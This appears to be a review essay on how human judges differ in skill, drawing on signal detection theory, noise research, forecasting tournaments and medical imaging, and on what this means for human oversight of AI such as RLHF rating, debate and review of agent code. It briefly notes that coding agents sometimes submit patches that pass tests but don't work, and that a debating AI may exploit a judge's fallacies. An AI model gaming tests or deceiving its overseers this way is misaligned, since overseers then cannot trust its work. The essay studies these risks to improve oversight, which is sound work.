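# Differences in skill among human judges, and what they mean for the oversight of AI

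## What makes one judge better than another?

Human oversight of AI means that people examine what an AI system produces or does, and then accept it, correct it or stop it. These people are judges in the sense used here, which covers anyone whose verdict on a case feeds into a later decision. People who preside in courtrooms are called "court judges". Judges who look at the same material often disagree, and some are right more often than others. Psychologists, doctors and forecasters have studied these differences for decades. AI safety researchers started more recently, because many of their methods depend at some step on a person telling good output from bad.

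### Where people judge AI

Human judgments of AI have the most far-reaching effects during training, because a model can learn a judge's mistake and repeat it in other answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model on those ratings. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists reasons these ratings can be wrong, including raters' limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots.

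People also check text, code and actions before anyone relies on them. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of them at Microsoft, who work with software agents, which are AI systems that plan and act on their own. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. Reviewing the agent's code was hard, and one shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Coding agents sometimes produce patches that pass the tests but don't work, so a reviewer who takes this shortcut will miss this kind of error every time.

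Finally, people grade tests of what AI systems can do, which is easy with an answer key. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* is about the harder cases, where a lack of expertise, money or time limits what human graders can assess.

In each setting, an organisation collects people's verdicts, combines them and acts on them. This process is an oversight pipeline, and its quality depends partly on who the judges are.

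### Catches, false alarms and thresholds

Suppose a judge reads a batch of AI answers, some of which contain an error, and flags the ones that look wrong. The judge's catch rate, also called sensitivity or hit rate, is the share of errors that the judge flags. The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the judge flags.

A catch rate alone doesn't measure a reviewer's skill, because a reviewer who flags everything catches every error. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) illustrates this with a memory test. Someone studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and says "yes, I saw that one" every time. They score 100%, but they may have a superb memory or none at all. The test can distinguish the two only if it also includes new faces. Wixted finds that researchers still rely on such scores surprisingly often, and a company makes the same mistake if it counts the known errors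 a reviewer caught but ignores the good work the reviewer rejected.

Signal detection theory, which Wixted describes, explains a judge's catch rate and false alarm rate in terms of the judge's threshold and discrimination. Every item arouses some suspicion in the judge. Faulty items arouse more on average, but the amounts vary, so some sound items look suspicious and some faulty ones look fine. In the simplest version of the theory, suspicion follows a bell curve for sound items and another bell curve, equally wide but centred higher, for faulty ones. The threshold is the amount of suspicion the judge needs before flagging an item. Discrimination is how well the judge separates sound items from faulty ones, whatever the threshold. It is measured by d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations.

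Nobody can observe suspicion directly, but the two rates are enough to recover the distance:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If the sound items are centred at 0, the faulty items are centred at d′ and the threshold is t, then the share of sound items above t gives z(false alarm rate) = −t, and the share of faulty items above t gives z(catch rate) = d′ − t. Subtracting the first from the second leaves d′, which doesn't depend on the threshold, and this is why the measure is useful. A judge who cannot tell good from bad has a d′ of 0. A judge with a d′ of 2 and a threshold midway between the two centres catches 84% of errors and raises false alarms on 16% of sound items.

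Now take two judges who review the same material.

| | Catch rate | False alarm rate | z(catch rate) | z(false alarm rate) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80% | 30% | 0.84 | −0.52 | about 1.37 |
| Judge B | 60% | 10% | 0.25 | −1.28 | about 1.53 |

A's catch rate is 20 percentage points higher than B's. But B is better at telling good items from bad, and catches fewer errors only because B needs to be more suspicious before flagging an item. The model predicts that B would catch about 84% of errors if B relaxed enough to flag 30% of sound items, as A does, and that A would catch about 53% if A became as strict as B. At any shared false alarm rate, B would catch somewhat more errors than A.

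Percent correct doesn't settle which judge is better either, because it depends on how many of the items are faulty. When half are faulty, both judges score 75%. When 50 in 1,000 are faulty, which is closer to what a reviewer of mostly good work sees, A scores 70.5% and B scores 88.5%, while a judge who never flagged anything would score 95%.

A is still the better choice for some jobs. In that batch of 1,000, A misses 10 errors and B misses 20, but A also sends back 285 sound items for a second look, against B's 95. If a missed error is a disaster and a second look is easy, A is more useful at their current thresholds, though B would be more useful than A with a lower threshold. Wixted notes that instructions, incentives and time pressure can all move a threshold. However, telling someone to be stricter does not make them better at distinguishing faulty items from sound ones.

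The best threshold also depends on whose work the judge is checking. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same model to people deciding whether to take an AI's advice. A neutral threshold works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. Accepting more of the AI's advice improves results when the AI is more accurate, but can do harm when the person is more accurate.

Experimental evidence suggests that threshold and discrimination can vary separately. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 lay participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Participants who saw the AI's recommendation, with or without explanations, needed less evidence to say yes than those who worked alone. Participants who got tools for exploring the evidence, but no recommendation,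 had roughly the same threshold as those who worked alone. The type of help had no significant effect on overall accuracy or d′, so anyone checking only those measures would have missed the change in threshold. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their thresholds were no different. Each participant judged only 20 puzzles and none was a professional reviewer, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to real oversight work. Still, the result is a reason to compare judges only when they use the same tools, since the tools can affect their thresholds.

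Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that signal detection theory suits the oversight of AI generally, for unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Counting a judge's catches and false alarms requires ground truth, meaning the right answer to each case, known independently of that judge. Someone may be able to look up the answer when the error is factual, but to assess unfairness they must first choose a standard of fairness. A judge who holds a different standard will score badly without having overlooked anything.

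The formula for d′ also fails when a judge catches everything or never raises a false alarm, because z of 100% or 0% is infinite. The usual fix, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry, is to count 25 catches out of 25 as 24.5, or 98%. d′ can also mislead if the two bell curves differ in width. An alternative is to plot the catch rate against the false alarm rate at many thresholds and measure the area under the resulting curve, which does not depend on the shape of the bell curves. A simpler option is to show the judge two items and ask which is better. This requires no threshold, so percent correct is a fair score. Raters who compare pairs of answers for RLHF work this way, but a reviewer who must approve or reject a single piece of code still needs a threshold.

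### Bias and noise

A d′ describes one judge. An organisation that employs many also needs to know how their errors add up, and Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, supply the vocabulary. Bias is error in a consistent direction. Noise is unwanted scatter, between judges or within one judge. In a summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein compare two teams of shooters: one team's shots all land low and to the left of the bullseye (bias), while the other team's land all around it (noise). (Many papers on signal detection call a judge's threshold a "response bias", which is a different idea.)

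For numerical judgments, mean squared error = bias² + noise², a formula that *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) restates for cancer doctors. If graders score AI essays 3 points too high on average, and their scores vary around that average with a standard deviation of 4, the mean squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. Removing the bias would reduce the error to 16, while removing the noise would reduce it to 9, even though every essay would still score 3 points too high.

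Kahneman and his co-authors split noise further:

- **Level noise** is a difference between judges' averages. One court judge gives longer sentences than a colleague across the same ten cases.
- **Pattern noise** is a difference in how judges respond to particular cases. A court judge who is lenient in general turns severe when the victim was especially vulnerable.
- **Occasion noise** is a difference within one judge from one time to another. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

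The squares add up here as well: total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise², with occasion noise counted inside pattern noise.

These categories fit the signal detection model fairly well. Reviewers with different thresholds produce level noise, which an organisation can reduce by agreeing on how much suspicion justifies a flag. Pattern and occasion noise increase the variation in how suspicious a single judge is of equally faulty items, so the two curves overlap more and d′ falls. A shared standard for flagging won't fix that. If all reviewers are too lax, or all overlook the same sort of error, the problem is bias.

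The distinction between noise and systematic error matters for training AI because the two have different remedies. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models a human judge as giving each possible answer to a question with some probability. Asking the judge enough times can correct for noise in the answers but not for systematic error, which a safe procedure has to withstand in some other way. One judge's consistent quirks are therefore noise in a large, varied pool of judges, but bias in a pipeline that relies on that judge alone.

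### The search for superjudges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, asked whether AI developers could find or produce unusually good judges. They were working on debate, a method in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. The developer trains both AIs to win, in the hope that telling the truth is the winning strategy against a capable judge. But if the judge falls for some fallacy, an AI may do best by using it, so debate could amplify weak judgment as well as strong.

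Their own trials were informal. In one, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and even the layperson who had sat in on the debate misunderstood the question and took the liar for the honest debater. In a later debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest debater. Two debates are too few to show how well people judge, but they suggest that a verdict depends on the debate's set-up as well as on the judge.

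Irving and Askell took encouragement from superforecasters, the small group of amateurs who had predicted world events better than their peers, and hoped by analogy to "find, train, or assemble" superjudges. Finding them requires a stable skill and a test that detects it, training them requires that people can learn the skill, and assembling them requires that a group can do what its members cannot do alone. Irving and Askell thought that aligning an advanced system might take tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short judgments, with the best judges given more weight or a supervisory role.

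Researchers still discuss this idea. UK AISI credits the 2019 paper as the inspiration for a set of open problems, such as whether to give less weight to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of people judging an AI that is usually but not always right, aimed in part to learn from the most successful judges and train models to imitate them. Much of the field's theory, however, leaves out individual differences. Scalable oversight methods, such as debate, are meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot check directly. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), current methods break a hard task into subtasks and assume that a single human can judge each one clearly and correctly. If people differ widely, that assumption may hold for only some reviewers.

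Irving and Askell listed seven questions for social scientists. Three concern the wording of questions, the rules of debate and teamwork. The other four are about the judges themselves:

1. **How skilled are people by default?** If a developer picked a judge at random and gave that person no training, would the resulting AI be safe?
2. **Can good judges be told from bad ones?** A developer might compare a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, of experts or of people with more time to think. Ideally the test would work without ground truth, and it must not skew the choice of judges in some new way.
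3. **Does the ability carry over from one domain to another?** Expert knowledge often does not. Irving and Askell thought that skill at weighing arguments might, and debate needs it to, because the AI will raise questions on which nobody has tested the judge.
4. **Can people learn to judge better?** Candidates include practice, peer review, tournaments and formal training in mapping out arguments.

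Developers most want good judges for questions to which nobody knows the answer, but nobody can score a judge on those questions. Irving and Askell proposed starting with cases where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not. Forecasting meets that condition naturally, since no one knows the answer when the forecaster commits to a number and everyone can look it up afterwards.

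## How much do forecasters differ, and does it last?

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence community, started a tournament in which five university groups competed to predict world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Its researchers ran experiments inside the tournament and scored thousands of people on the same questions. Their data show how much forecasters differ, how long the differences last and part of what causes them.

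### The Brier score

Forecasters in the project gave probabilities, which the researchers graded with the Brier score. This score is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the forecast and reality (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it didn't). It ranges from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of someone who puts 90% on an event, and so 10% on its not happening. The score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.5 either way.

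Forecasters do best under this rule by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely, and says so, will score 0.18 if it happens and 0.98 if it doesn't, an average of 0.42 if the belief is right. Rounding up to 100% would score 0 or 2, for a worse average of 0.6. Giving a probability also requires no threshold, so two forecasters can't differ merely in how much suspicion they need before they report a concern, as two reviewers of AI output can.

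### The Good Judgment Project

The forecasters were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree who had taken about two hours of psychological and political tests. Their average age was 36, and 83% were men. The project paid those who answered enough questions $150 for the first season and $250 for the second, regardless of their accuracy. IARPA chose the questions, one of which was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Each question stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their forecasts until it closed. They were scored on 85 questions in the first season and 114 in the second.

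The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them about 45 minutes of training in reasoning with probabilities. After the first season, they took the five best forecasters from each of 12 experimental conditions, roughly the top 2%. They put these 60 people, the first superforecasters, into five elite teams. The table gives average Brier scores in the second season for questions open for at least a month.

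| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last week. In the middle column, a forecaster who put 56% on the right answer to every yes/no question would score 0.39, and one who put 69% on it would score 0.19. The gap is large, but superforecasters were still far from certain of the right answers.

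Forecasters could pick which questions to answer, so a good raw score might reflect a choice of easy questions. Mellers and colleagues therefore also compared each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question, and superforecasters still led every other group by a wide margin.

### How long the differences last

The forecasters with the best scores in the first season did not slip back towards the average in the second, as they would have if their scores had been luck. The best-known figures come from Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, as cited in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, whereas with pure luck only about 2% would have stayed in the top 2%. The correlation between all forecasters' scores in successive years was about 0.65. This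 means that one year's scores account for about 42% of the variation in the next year's, which leaves plenty of room for people to move up and down.

The 70% may be inflated, because the superforecasters spent the following year in elite teams, which could have helped them stay on top. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) gives better evidence because it leaves the superforecasters out. It covers 743 people who took part in both seasons and made at least 30 predictions. Their average Brier score was 0.30, against 0.53 for someone who gave every possible answer the same probability. After the first 25 questions had closed, of which people had attempted 15 on average, the researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters and followed both groups through the other 174 questions. The gap between the groups never closed, and it averaged 0.54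 standard deviations of the scores on a question.

The skill was also fairly general. People who forecast well for one region of the world tended to do well for others, and the same held for short and long questions and for different answer formats. A single factor accounted for much of the variation. This is relevant to Irving and Askell's hope that good judgment carries over between domains, though all the questions were about politics and economics, and nearly all resolved within about a year.

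I would not read all of this consistency as ability, however.

Some forecasters worked in teams for both seasons and others worked alone for both. Team members did better, so part of the lasting difference between forecasters came from their working conditions.

### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, asked what made the better forecasters more accurate. Their BIN model separates the effects of bias, information and noise on accuracy, and they introduce it with a game. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability that both tosses land heads. A forecaster who knows nothing more should say 25%. The average Brier scores below follow from this set-up.

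| Forecaster | Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | Always 25% | 0.375 |
| Has information: sees the first toss | 0% after tails, 50% after heads | 0.25 |
| Is biased: thinks heads comes up 60% of the time | Always 36% | about 0.40 |
| Is noisy: sees an unrelated toss and takes it for the first | 0% after tails, 50% after heads | 0.50 |

The informed forecaster gives each probability as often as the noisy one does. Their forecasts differ only in whether they correlate with the outcome, and the noisy forecaster would do as well by always saying 50%. Noise therefore has a narrower meaning here than in Kahneman's work. It doesn't include disagreement that comes from people having different genuine clues.

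For real events, the model adds up all the relevant evidence, including evidence nobody has yet, into one number, Z*. The event happens if Z* is above zero. Z* follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, centred so that events happen as often as they do in the data. The forecaster has a reading of the evidence, Z, which is also a number on this scale. Then:

- bias = average of Z − average of Z*
- information = covariance of Z and Z* (how far they move together)
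- noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is enough to predict perfectly. The forecaster turns the reading into a probability:

forecast = Φ(Z / √(1 − information))

Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a proportion, which reverses the z in the formula for d′. With information of 0.36, a reading of 0.4 gives a forecast of Φ(0.5), or 69%. If noise raises the reading to 0.8, the forecast rises to Φ(1), or 84%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new.

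The formula assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. Without this assumption the model couldn't be estimated, because people who knew would correct for both, and their forecasts would look like those of unbiased, noise-free people with less information. Even with this assumption, no one can tell from a single forecast whether an error came from bias, noise or a lack of information. Satopää and colleagues therefore estimated the average level of each component for whole groups across many questions, then calculated how much each contributed to the difference in Brier scores between two groups. Each component's contribution depends on the order in which the components change, so they averaged over all six orders.

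They applied this to forecasts made 30 days before a question resolved, and found that the gains from training, from teams and from selecting and grouping superforecasters came mainly from less noise, even though the training was meant to remove biases. Bias mattered too. Trained ordinary teams overestimated the chance that the status quo would change, with a bias of 0.22, while superforecasters slightly underestimated it, with a bias of −0.09. *Want better forecasting?*, a summary from Good Judgment, the company that Mellers co-founded to sell superforecasters' predictions, also ranks less noise first among their advantages, ahead of less bias and better information.

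The model gives each group a single level each of bias, information and noise, so it can't show how individual superforecasters differ. It also combines every source of noise, from faulty memory to trouble turning a vague hunch into a number. An organisation that wanted to copy the superforecasters would still have to work out which sources to reduce.

### Found or made?

Superforecasters were selected, but they also worked together in teams. Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues conclude in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". They attribute superforecasters' performance to ability and thinking style, task-specific skills, motivation, and a stimulating environment. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, members of the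 elite teams were more likely than other forecasters to share news and ask their teammates questions.

The second-season scores allow a rough breakdown of the superforecasters' lead. In the middle weeks of a question, superforecasters beat untrained people working alone by 0.20 (0.39 against 0.19). Trained people in ordinary teams, not selected for skill, beat the same untrained group by 0.11. So training and ordinary teamwork could account for about half of the superforecasters' lead. The remaining 0.09 combines the effects of talent, elite teammates and a flattering title. Separating these would have required a group of top performers who kept working alone or in ordinary teams, which the project didn't have.

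More accurate forecasters also tended to put in more effort. In the 2015 study of 743 forecasters, accuracy correlated most strongly with how often people updated their forecasts (−0.49, negative because lower Brier scores are better). Time spent thinking before a forecast had a correlation of −0.30. Tests of intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness taken beforehand predicted accuracy less well than these habits did. Part of the advantage of updating comes from having more recent news. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at each person's first forecast on a question, the effect of updating disappeared, while the other associations stayed strong. It is also unclear which way the causation runs, since people who are good at forecasting may enjoy it more and come back more often.

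All of these people had volunteered, and the 743 had kept going for two years. They also scored well above a sample of first-year university students on a test of abstract reasoning. Employees assigned to check AI output probably vary more in ability, and the least enthusiastic among them are certainly less enthusiastic than any of these forecasters. The spread in skill among forecasters is therefore a poor guide to the spread among reviewers, even if the same methods can measure both.

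### Human and AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their track records and clear explanations, with a team of the ten best bots, chosen for their performance on separate questions. The score for each yes/no question is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability), where each probability is the one that team gave to the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, meaning they typically put about 18% less probability on the right answer. By spring 2026 their average was −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the following season, a statistical tie (p = 0.935).

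Skill still varies among both the professionals and the bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of the best ten.

In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, humans took the top two places in spring 2026 and an AI came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* called this a dead heat, because a cup has only about fifty questions and luck plays a large part. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on 20 August, with the summer cup still under way, a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places. Luck plays a large part in those standings too.

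ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters. It halves the Brier scale, so always saying 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, earlier than projected, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms.

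The superforecasters in this comparison last gave predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate their performance to questions they never saw. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, without the discussion that helped them in the original tournament, and that some models had copied the market prices they were shown. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the first objection fits the project's own evidence on teams and updating. That objection applies less to the Metaculus contest, because the professionals there forecast at the same time as the bots and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The professionals and the bots still came out level.

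### Questions that resolve

All of these comparisons depend on having many questions with clear answers. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise anyone with the resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and then pick the top 2%. They add that not every setting allows this.

Writing such questions takes work. When IARPA asked whether China would have a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in 2012, it had to define "significant" in advance, as at least 20 infections and five casualties. Professional intelligence analysts often make vaguer forecasts, without numbers. Mellers and colleagues note that these are hard to score and that analysts often get no feedback. Some analysts may well be superforecasters, but their employers would have trouble identifying them.

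## How much do doctors differ in reading scans and slides?

Radiologists interpret medical images, and pathologists examine tissue under a microscope. Their work is more like reviewing AI output than forecasting is. They review a stream of mostly unremarkable cases chosen by someone else, and each case ends in a decision, such as whether to recall a woman for more tests after a breast X-ray (a mammogram). So a doctor needs a threshold for acting as well as the ability to see disease. Ground truth is also often available, because a biopsy or a later cancer can show whether the doctor was right.

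### Mammograms and chest X-rays

Researchers can compare radiologists by giving many of them the same test set, or by following up routine work to see which patients turned out to be ill. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* used a test set of 200 mammograms. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) used chest X-rays with 15 possible findings. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* followed up 106,093 mammograms from routine Dutch screening, and *How does age affect baseline screening mammography performance measures?* used US screening records.

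| Source | Readers | Catch rates | False alarm rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy* (test set) | 28 | 63–97% | 15–66% |
| Yu and colleagues (test set) | 140 | 20–93% | 1–19% |
| *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (routine) | 8 | 52–75% | average 0.8% |
| *How does age affect baseline screening mammography performance measures?* (routine, 10th to 90th percentile) | US radiologists | 68–89% | 5–17% |

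Luck widens these ranges. The test set of 200 mammograms contained only about 30 cancers, so even 28 equally good readers would have had catch rates from roughly 70% to 97%. But luck can't explain the spread in false alarm rates. The set included about 170 healthy women, so equally strict readers would nearly all have had rates within 8 percentage points of the 36% average. In Yu and colleagues' study, most radiologists read just 30 cases without AI help, and some of the findings were rare. The extremes are therefore less informative than the middle half of the radiologists, whose catch rates lay within about 15 points of each other.

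Differences in threshold explain part of the remaining variation. The Dutch radiologists who referred more women for tests also caught more cancers (a correlation of 0.75, although with only eight radiologists the true figure could be far lower). US radiologists who raise more false alarms also tend to catch more cancers. The difference between the two countries is even larger. The median US radiologist raises false alarms on 10.6% of healthy women, about 13 times the Dutch average, and catches 81% of cancers, compared with 64% in the Netherlands. Follow-up periods differ, so the catch rates aren't strictly comparable, but the Dutch programme clearly has a much higher threshold for referral.

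In England's breast screening programme, two readers examine most mammograms. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, analysed decisions about 401,682 women whose two readers had worked independently. The readers agreed about 97% of the women who had been screened before, but most of these women were obviously healthy. At least one reader wanted to recall 16,208 women in this group, and both readers wanted to recall only 46% of them. When at least one reader wanted to recall a woman who had cancer or developed it by her next screening, the other reader had passed her as healthy 17% of the time.

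Agreement was lowest when both readers had high recall rates. Quinn and colleagues suggest that these readers were recalling different extra women, most of them healthy. This is pattern or occasion noise, because readers who differed only in threshold would recall much the same women when both had low thresholds.

### What a test shows about real work

British screening readers have to take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that sends them sets of 60 mammograms with more cancers and harder cases than they normally see. *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, gives results for 552 readers, about two-thirds of those in the national programme. On 120 mammograms, they caught 90% of the cancers on average and wrongly flagged 24% of the cancer-free cases.

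These averages hide a gap between new and experienced readers. In an abstract for the *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2016* (2016), Yan Chen compared 59 newcomers with 726 experienced readers on the same set. The newcomers caught 73% of cancers and the experienced readers 86%. The abstract is inconsistent about false alarms: it describes the newcomers' rate as higher, but the printed figures are 14% for newcomers and 16% for experienced readers. Either way, d′ calculated from the group averages is lower for the newcomers (about 1.7 against 2.1 on the printed figures), so they didn't miss more cancers merely because they were stricter about what to recall.

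A test is useful for choosing readers only if it predicts their real work. Chen and colleagues compared 533 readers' test results with three years of screening records and found a weak correlation (Kendall's tau of 0.141), though they called it strong in the *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2018* (2018). Ignoring ties, this means that if you pick two readers at random, the one who did better on the test also did better in practice about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The study measured performance in practice by the share of recalled women who had cancer, which depends on a reader's threshold for recall as well as on skill.

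A later analysis in *British Society of Breast Radiology* (2019) used a threshold-free score for the PERFORMS test, the area under the curve. It sorted 447 readers into four groups by their real-life cancer detection and recall rates. Readers who detected many cancers scored higher on the test than those who detected few and recalled many healthy women. But the reported statistics imply that the grouping accounts for less than 4% of the variation in test scores. PERFORMS looks like a poor way to rank competent readers, though it may help to spot someone in serious difficulty, which is one of its purposes.

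### Breast biopsies

Pathologists disagree most about borderline cases. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015), by Joann Elmore and colleagues, compared an expert panel's diagnoses with those of 115 US pathologists, who each read 60 biopsies. The pathologist Andrew Beck reports in *Progress in Medicine* (2015) that the 115 matched the panel on 96% of readings of invasive cancer, but on only 48% of readings of atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancer. They rated about a third of the atypia readings as less serious than the panel did, and about a sixth as more serious.

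The ground truth here is itself a judgment. In a related study, *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures*, three experienced pathologists diagnosed 240 slides independently and then held several meetings to agree on an answer for each. A pathologist who disagrees with such a panel about atypia may be applying a different standard, as someone judging fairness might.

But pathologists don't apply their own standards consistently either. According to figures in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists who saw the same material again months later repeated their diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer, 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells still confined to the milk ducts) and 53% for atypia. So they agreed with themselves about atypia only slightly more often than they agreed with the experts. Much of the disagreement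 must be occasion noise, and a hospital can't remove it by finding a pathologist who is always right about atypia, because there may not be one.

### Separating skill from threshold

In routine work, each doctor sees different patients, so a radiologist who diagnoses more disease may have sicker patients. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) avoids this problem by using records from the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to former members of the US armed forces. When an emergency patient there needs a chest X-ray, the image goes to one of the radiologists on duty. Among patients at the same hospital at similar times, the choice of radiologist is close to random. Over many patients, the radiologists being compared therefore see about the same share of people with pneumonia.

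The records show how often each radiologist diagnosed pneumonia. They also show how often a patient whom the radiologist had cleared came back with pneumonia soon afterwards, which counts as a miss. False alarms are invisible, because a patient treated for a pneumonia that never existed looks like a successful treatment. The equal share of sick patients fills this gap:

- catches = patients with pneumonia − misses
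- false alarms = diagnoses − catches

Here is an invented example, in which two radiologists each see 1,000 patients, 50 of them with pneumonia.

| | Diagnoses | Misses | Catches | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist C | 70 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 2.7 |
| Radiologist D | 100 | 15 | 35 | 65 | 2.0 |
| Radiologist D, held to 70 diagnoses | 70 | 19.5 | 30.5 | 39.5 | 2.0 |

If C and D were equally skilled, the one who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases. D diagnoses more patients but also misses more cases, so a difference in threshold alone cannot explain their results.

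Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that radiologists who diagnosed more patients with pneumonia also tended to miss more cases. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a missed pneumonia from 0.2% to 1.8%. Using a model much like the two bell curves of signal detection theory, they attributed 39% of the variation in diagnosis rates to differences in skill.

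A guideline that makes everyone equally strict would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates, but it could leave patients worse off. In the last row of the table, D has to match C's 70 diagnoses without becoming more skilled, and so raises 25.5 fewer false alarms but misses 4.5 more patients. Patients are worse off if one missed pneumonia does more harm than six needless diagnoses. A less skilled radiologist is less sure about any given X-ray and, when misses do more harm than false alarms, is right to diagnose more readily. A uniform threshold would prevent this. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu estimated that radiologists do treat a miss as several times worse than a needless diagnosis, and that the less skilled ones diagnose more readily. Chan and colleagues favour policies that raise skill, because training that brought D up to C's level would reduce both misses and false alarms.

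The 39% figure depends on the model used to estimate it, and the count of misses leaves out patients who recovered without a diagnosis or sought care elsewhere. The comparison of diagnoses with misses is more reliable, and it should worry anyone who manages reviewers of AI output by their flag rates, because the reviewer who flags the most may also miss the most. Telling that reviewer to flag less could make their work worse.

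### Practice and feedback

Readers vary widely in how much practice they get. England's programme requires them to read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. In *Film-reading workload in the West Midlands*, Rogers, Bradley and colleagues (2012) found that individual readers in the region had reported between 35 and 49,053 cases over three years, though some had not worked there for the whole period.

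Doctors who practice regularly seem to be more skilled, but they don't always catch more disease. Of the 28 radiologists who read the same 200 mammograms, the 21 who routinely interpreted mammograms caught 85% of the cancers, and the other seven caught 84%. The routine readers did have a lower false alarm rate, at 34% against 44%. Elmore and colleagues also found that pathologists who handled fewer breast biopsies a week disagreed with the expert panel more often.

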